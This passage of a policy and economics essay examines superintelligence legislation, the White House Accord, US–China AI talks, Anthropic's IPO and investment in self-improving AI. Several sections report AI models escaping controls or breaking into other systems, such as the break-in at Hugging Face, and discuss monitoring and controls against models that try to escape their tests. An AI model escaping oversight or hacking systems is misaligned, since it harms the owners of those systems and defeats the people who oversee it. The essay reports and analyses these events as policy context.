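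The definition of superintelligence matters a great deal with penalties like these. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human abilities across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the first definition, since they match people at programming, translation and much of mathematics, but it would be harder to argue that they meet the second.

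Incidents also helped prompt the bill. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders's office said it was necessary because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or broken into other systems. These incidents probably explain the bill's timing better than they explain its permanent ban on a machine that may not yet exist, since legislators who only wanted to prevent break-ins could have set rules for testing and computer security. Casar also said the bill would stop AI from developing new AI in place of people, which is close to a ban on recursive self-improvement.

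### How one premise supports opposite policies

In June 2025, Dario Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because he thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. Supporters of the ban could have used the same forecast to argue that fifty sets of rules would slow America down when speed mattered most. The forecast does not settle which side is right, because people who accept it still have to decide whether anyone could control such powerful AI and whether a rival would stop developing it if they stopped.

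| | The rival would stop too | The rival would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| We could control the machine | Both sides can afford to slow down | Race to build it first |
| We could not control the machine | Agree to a joint halt | Winning does not help, so try to stop the rival |

Bessent's position is closest to the top right. Sanders and Casar are in the bottom row, and their bill covers both columns because it calls for international agreements and for export controls to stop anyone abroad from building superintelligence. Officials who want to win the race and legislators who want to forbid it can therefore support the same restrictions on chips. Better evidence of self-improvement would not reconcile them, because METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed gives one side a reason to hurry and the other a reason to ban the technology sooner.

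### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made four main commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- They will monitor what their models can do and how well they are aligned, and ensure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
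- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, so the accord does not cover Microsoft's plans for "humanist superintelligence".

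Under the accord, a company promises to fix a model if an auditor finds that it keeps trying to escape from its tests. But none of the four commitments sets a deadline or requires the company to stop training in the meantime or tell the public. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but didn't might still be penalized under existing law for misleading people.

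Despite its title, the accord has little to do with superintelligence. The commitments mention hacking and the risk of biological and chemical attacks, but not AI that automates AI research. The summer's break-ins and the companies' wish to avoid stricter rules explain the accord better than belief in a singularity does. It could still be useful, because an outside auditor might notice a problem that a company missed.

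### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face came two months later, so it can't have caused the talks, though it may have influenced their outcome. Trade may have been as important as safety. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes September's AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, and Treasury Secretary Bessent took part.

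After the September summit between the United States and China, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's computers, China could decide that the incident wasn't serious enough to report, and it would be hard to show that China had broken the agreement. Executive Order 14434 made "super intelligence" the US government's term for all AI, so the dialogue's name isn't evidence that the two governments share a belief in superintelligence.

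In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This extends a November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", so an officer who approved 500 AI-chosen targets in a single minute could count as involved.

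Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain the technology in his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The countries have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but neither has agreed to slow its development of AI.

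### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that both arguments share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. After a method is invented, people still have to turn it into products, learn to use them, and reorganise their work around them. Factory owners, for example, got little benefit from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took about forty years.

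Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to limit AI's power during this long process. A hospital will not let a system prescribe drugs just because it passes medical exams. The system also has to be reliable with actual patients, and regulators and insurers will want evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient, with better computer security, incident reporting and research on how people use AI. They oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few hands, because this would concentrate power and fail badly if one of those models leaked.

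Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly technology spreads is convincing, and it is a good answer to anyone who expects a laboratory breakthrough to transform the economy within months. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore self-improvement, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model exists. Slow adoption also did not protect Hugging Face, which had not adopted the models that broke into it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the break-in was an ordinary computer security failure with ordinary remedies.

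### Whether distant visions crowd out present harms

Critics complain that visions of superintelligence distract governments from what AI does now. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, argues that the promise of superintelligence leads governments to neglect clean energy, education and climate monitoring, and that appeals to national security help override the usual objections. Others think warnings of extinction take attention away from surveillance, discrimination and the power of large companies. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says the danger is "technofascists" and that superintelligence isn't coming.

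In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which had worried them more than catastrophe to begin with. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. But legislators have limited time and agencies limited budgets, so a government might still neglect one problem while dealing with the other.

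Legislation gives the complaint little support. The EU's AI Act covers the most capable models, but it also restricts surveillance and discriminatory software. In 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same legislative session as SB 53. The critics have a stronger case in Britain, where the government said, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute, that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute's new priorities, crime and national security, also involve present harms.

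The case that hope for superintelligence has harmed policy is somewhat stronger. The proposed ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing many rules about discrimination and other present harms, and its supporters argued that America had to stay ahead in AI. Donovan's broader claim about climate and education is harder to establish, because politicians who cite superintelligence when cutting those budgets may have wanted to cut them anyway.

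### Since the midterms

The Democrats' victory in November has made federal AI laws more likely, but it was not a vote on superintelligence. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local contests. Voters did pass more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. In an exit poll reported in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Many of these voters would presumably have chosen the same party anyway, and people can oppose data centres because of noise or electricity bills.

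Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the new Congress to begin with a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders said in early December that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. But the leading proposals are federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Some legislators also want companies to keep an off switch. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could support most of these proposals.

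Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The article also predicts that Congress will become much less likely to override state AI laws, since most Democratic proposals would let states go further than the federal rules. Legislators have not yet settled whether federal law will override state laws.

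With 56 seats in the Senate, the Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump can veto whatever they pass. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, with the 259 House seats they have won so far, about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. According to National Law Review, bills on children's online safety and chip export controls have the best chance of passing.

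## What the vision has changed in investment

Investors risk money on what they expect, so their decisions are better evidence of their beliefs than speeches are. But most AI investors don't need to believe in a singularity, because AI companies also have customers. To separate the two motives, suppose AI stopped improving tomorrow. A cloud company that bought chips because customers were waiting to rent them would probably still get its money back. Someone who backed a company with no product, in the hope that it would build a superintelligence, would lose nearly everything.

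### Companies without a product

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024. They said its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and argued that this focus would protect their research from short-term commercial pressure. Investors valued the company at about $5 billion that September and at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no revenue. Later in 2025, Sutskever said the plan might change, partly because it would be valuable for people to see powerful AI at work before a superintelligence arrived.

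Recursive Superintelligence, Richard Socher's company, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Alphabet's venture capital firm, co-led the investment and summarises the company's thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code". Recursive plans to build a system that experiments on itself, finds its weaknesses, writes tests for them and rewrites its code. The company's first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI before moving on to drugs, batteries and fusion power.

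GV's summary leaves out the model's weights, which come from training rather than from code that someone wrote. Four of Recursive's employees worked with its co-founder Jeff Clune on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which never changed its model's weights. GV therefore has good evidence that the team can build a system that improves itself in a narrow sense, but much less evidence that the improvement would continue.

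Investors may also be paying for the staff. GV writes that the companies it looks for are "human capital companies at their core". In 2025, Meta hired Daniel Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's founders, after reportedly trying to buy the whole company. If a rival might pay billions for a company's team, the company's investors could get their money back even if nobody built a superintelligence. So even these two valuations, the clearest cases of investment based on the vision, do not measure belief in it exactly.

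### How a small chance can justify a large outlay

Suppose an investor can buy a stake in such a company for $1 billion. There is a 1 per cent chance that the company will build a self-improving AI and the stake will be worth $300 billion. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. The expected value is $3 billion, three times the price, so the investor could be right to buy despite almost certainly losing the whole $1 billion. Venture capitalists make many bets of this kind because one success can pay for all the failures.

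The 1 per cent chance is the weakest part of the calculation. The investor breaks even if the chance is one in 300. If it is one in 1,000, the stake is worth only $300 million and the investor loses money on average. Current evidence cannot distinguish one in 100 from one in 1,000. A founder can also make up for a lower probability by promising a larger payoff, and nobody can check either number.

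Investors' estimates of each company's chance of winning can look sensible separately even when they cannot all be right. If an intelligence explosion would give one company a decisive lead, there can be only one winner. If 20 start-ups each convince their investors that they have a 10 per cent chance of being that winner, the investors are collectively counting on two winners, so at least some of them have paid too much.

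A company might also succeed without its investors collecting the $300 billion. Competitors could copy the system and drive down prices, a government could take control of it, or its owners might be unable to control it. OpenAI warned its early investors in writing that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and that they might be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

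Expected value also ignores how much the investor can afford to lose. A fund that made 100 independent bets at these odds would have a 37 per cent chance of losing all of them. Bets on self-improving AI are not independent, because whatever stopped one company, such as ideas getting harder to find, would probably stop most of the others. Finally, the calculation counts only the investor's gains and losses, but if success led to disaster, most of the people hurt would not be shareholders.

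### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic has products and customers, so investors could compare its vision with its accounts. On 1 June 2026 it confidentially filed its plans to sell shares, and three days later, as the Miami Herald pointed out, it published its warning about self-improvement. It made the filing public on 26 October. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The seven co-founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors, so people who bought the shares got almost no say in how fast Anthropic develops AI.

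According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic suggested that its opportunity was worth about $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. One per cent of that would be $400 billion a year. But if several companies sold AI that could do an accountant's job, competition would push the price well below an accountant's salary. The figure is also closer to a vision than a forecast, because it comes with no expected market share or date for reaching it.

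*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business is "closing the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. However, UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the company does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Both can be true if people keep directing the research. But a rival that did without them might go faster, and on this reading of the filing Anthropic would then lose.

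Anthropic's October filing warned that AI-assisted research could improve models faster than the company could develop safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. A week later, the company said its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules.

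METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, between the two filings, which may explain the change. Companies also often revise these documents after questions from the SEC's staff, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains.

Anthropic qualified its warning by saying that it had not found any existing model that crossed the threshold. But it was still evaluating the data, and it admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice accelerations in the past. This weakens the assurance, because a company that is slow to notice an acceleration could truthfully say that it hasn't found one after it has begun. A few days later, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the acceleration had already begun.

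### How a warning can attract investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Companies have a strong legal reason to include such warnings. Under American law, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the prospectus omits an important fact or gets one wrong, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Because adding a warning costs almost nothing and omitting one could cost billions, a company may list a risk even if it doesn't think it likely.

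The same law makes a prospectus more trustworthy about facts than a podcast or an essay. Altman could say that we were in the singularity, and share buyers couldn't sue him if he was wrong. Anthropic would have had more to lose by making up the acceleration, though "may imminently" is so vague that it would be hard to prove false.

Anthropic's warning that AI may soon speed up its research may attract ambitious investors as well as deter cautious ones. Most risk factors, such as a possible fire at a chipmaker's factory, only put investors off. But investors can take this one as a sign that Anthropic's models are getting better faster, possibly faster than its rivals' models.

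Readers disagreed about how frankly Anthropic's prospectus discussed existential risk. The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) called it "unparalleled in its willingness to discuss existential risk". Mowshowitz complained that it mentions the risk only briefly and plays it down. Both can be right, because the newspaper was comparing it with other companies' prospectuses, few of which have had reason to discuss human extinction, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what he thinks the danger is.

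Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, and they began trading on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The price soon fell. Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, sold 830,000 shares on 27 November at about $90 to $92, according to his *Form 4* (Rao, 2026). Those prices were nearly a fifth below the first trade but still above the offering price.

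On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow the wider pace of development by itself. Both can be true, since a company can hold back an unsafe model while building the next one as fast as before.

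### When AGI was a contract term

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave the definition of AGI legal consequences. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later committed about $13 billion in total. In return, it got a share of the revenue and rights to use OpenAI's technology, but only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

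A judgement about what machines could do was therefore worth billions of dollars, and it would be made by the board of OpenAI, the company that stood to gain. The reported agreement to tie AGI to $100 billion of profits protected Microsoft, since OpenAI could not meet that condition just by announcing an impressive model. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in February 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His criticism was reasonable, though he also had more to lose from such a claim than almost anyone.

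OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer time. The companies changed the terms again in April 2026, three months before Altman said that the singularity had begun. OpenAI agreed to share revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress.

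The vague clause mattered little while AGI seemed remote. As AGI came to seem closer, each company risked an enormous lawsuit over a term that researchers could not define, which may be why they made the contract depend less on it. Another reason was that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike a company whose largest contract could change based on a panel's opinion.

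### Capital spending and revenue

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year in September. The four companies' planned spending was almost five times the combined revenue of the two AI developers at those annual rates.

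This comparison exaggerates the gap. The four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising, their own AI and thousands of other customers. Much of the equipment lasts for several years. If all of it lasted five years, the 2026 spending would average $145 billion a year, which is close to the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. But those two companies also have to pay for staff, electricity and other expenses, and their suppliers will probably buy even more chips in 2027. Revenue on this scale can justify a good part of the spending, but the rest makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

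Anthropic's spending commitments show the same mixture. It has agreed to buy or lease about $895.4 billion of computing power and other things, which is roughly 11 years of revenue at October's rate. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months. The company could pay that from current revenue if it had few other costs, and it has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. National Law Review adds that Anthropic expects it may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed amount. Rijo writes that the commitments run for about two decades, so Anthropic could probably meet them without an intelligence explosion, but not if its customers left.

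A company can lose money by committing to too little computing power in advance as well as too much. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on $5 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and $2 billion of charges for matching donations. A company that expects to grow can save a lot by signing long-term contracts early, but it still has to pay for them if the growth doesn't come.

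### Paying for the forecast to come true

Investment is the most direct way for a forecast to help bring about what it predicts. People who expect powerful AI buy shares in the companies that might build it, which lets those companies raise money cheaply. The companies then buy chips, train larger models and run more experiments, and the improved models attract customers and more investors. Anthropic also raised money from its suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy a total of $26 billion of its shares privately at the offer price, and nearly all of Anthropic's commitments are for the kinds of things these companies sell.

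Investment can make AI better without making it improve itself, because investors' belief in the singularity can't change the returns to research. If those returns (*r*) are 0.4, a trillion dollars of extra computing power will produce better models but no software-driven intelligence explosion. Investors could still make the weaker prediction, that AI will get better, come true and then mistake it for the stronger one, that AI will improve itself explosively.

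Spending also cannot keep growing at this rate for long. If the $725 billion grew by 77 per cent every year, it would exceed $7 trillion by 2030, nearly a quarter of what the US economy now produces. Advanced chip factories and power stations take years to build, so extra money may at first only raise prices. The loop also works in reverse. If investors lost confidence, companies would buy fewer chips, models would improve more slowly, and the doubters would seem to have been right.

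### What interest rates suggest

Share prices are a poor measure of whether investors expect a singularity. AI companies could earn huge profits without one, and their shares would be worthless if a singularity killed everyone. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) instead, in their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* and a later working paper.

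Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. So does someone who expects to be dead. If many people expected either, more of them would want to borrow and fewer to lend, and interest rates would rise. The test therefore works for those who expect abundance and for those who expect extinction. A standard formula gives the approximate size of the effect:

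*i* = *d* + θ*g* + *x*

*i* is the real interest rate, *d* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their spending, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar matters half as much to someone who spends twice as much. With θ at 1, *d* at 1 per cent, growth at 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent a year, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish count as transformative, would raise it to 31 per cent.

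Few investors are certain how fast the economy will grow, however. The table shows the interest rate on a one-year loan when people think growth will be either 2 or 30 per cent, calculated exactly rather than with the approximate formula.

| Chance of 30 per cent growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 15.5 per cent |
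| 100 per cent | 31.3 per cent |

In early 2023, long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2 per cent, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. By the end of 2025, the longest inflation-protected government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 per cent, still far below what they would yield if investors were confident of explosive growth. But a 1 per cent chance of such growth raises the rate by only about a fifth of a percentage point, too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. Every investor could therefore hold the beliefs that justify the purchase in the $1 billion example without a detectable effect on bond yields.

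One objection to the test is that markets may be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who knows better could profit by borrowing or by betting against long-term bonds. That is difficult in practice because an investor who made the bet ten years too early might run out of money before being proved right, and even the richest believers have little money compared with the size of the government debt market.

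The effect on interest rates also depends on who would get rich. If most people expect AI to take their jobs while a few shareholders collect the gains, they may save more now, which would lower rates. Rates could also rise because companies borrow heavily to build data centres from which they expect only ordinary profits. The test is best at ruling out that the typical investor confidently expects everyone to be rich or dead soon.

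In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term interest rates typically fell around the major AI model releases of 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. The simplest interpretation is that investors came to expect less growth, or to think that both utopia and extinction were less likely. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were few releases and other news also affects bonds. Still, if each new model had convinced bond investors that explosive growth was near, we would expect rates to have risen.

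### Whether this is a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what future profits can justify, kept going by buyers who expect to sell to someone else for more. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) notes that Anthropic went public despite investors' fears of a bubble. The best evidence for a bubble is how much of the spending depends on growth that hasn't happened yet, and the circular deals between AI companies and their suppliers. If a chipmaker buys $1 billion of a customer's shares and the customer spends that money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $1 billion in sales even though no outsider has paid for anything.

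Circular deals probably explain only a small part of Anthropic's finances, since the $26 billion from its suppliers is about 3 per cent of what it has committed to spend. But owning shares in a customer can still distort a supplier's judgement. Google holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, so Google gains as both a shareholder and a supplier when others think Anthropic will succeed.

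The main reply is that the revenue is real and growing very fast. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. In October, annualised revenue rose by another $10 billion, a pace of about 48 per cent a quarter.

Suppose that Anthropic eventually becomes an ordinary successful company, which keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit and is worth 25 times its yearly profit. To be worth $1.5 trillion, its value at the offer price, it would need $60 billion of yearly profit and therefore $200 billion of revenue, about two and a half times October's rate. That is demanding for a company that made an operating loss in its latest quarter, and shareholders would also want a return for waiting, but it doesn't require a singularity. The same calculation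 can't be done for Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may depend indirectly on the vision. A start-up might buy Claude with money from venture capitalists who expect AI to transform everything, and Anthropic's sales would fall if those investors lost faith. However, Outlook India reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year. Those companies can pay for Claude out of their own profits, though they could cancel it if it proved less useful than they had hoped.

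Analysts using the same accounts valued the shares very differently. The Tech Portal cites an estimate of $92 from Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research. The market price may also change when more owners are free to sell. Most existing shareholders must hold at least part of their stake for up to 180 days after the listing, and the co-founders for up to a year.

A bubble in AI investment would be weak evidence about whether AI can improve itself. Investors in the late 1990s were right that the internet would transform commerce, but Amazon's shares still lost more than 90 per cent of their value when the dot-com bubble burst. Telecoms companies went bankrupt after laying too much optical fibre, which others then used at low prices for decades. AI companies that failed would leave behind buildings, power connections and trained models, but their chips would be out of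 date within a few years.
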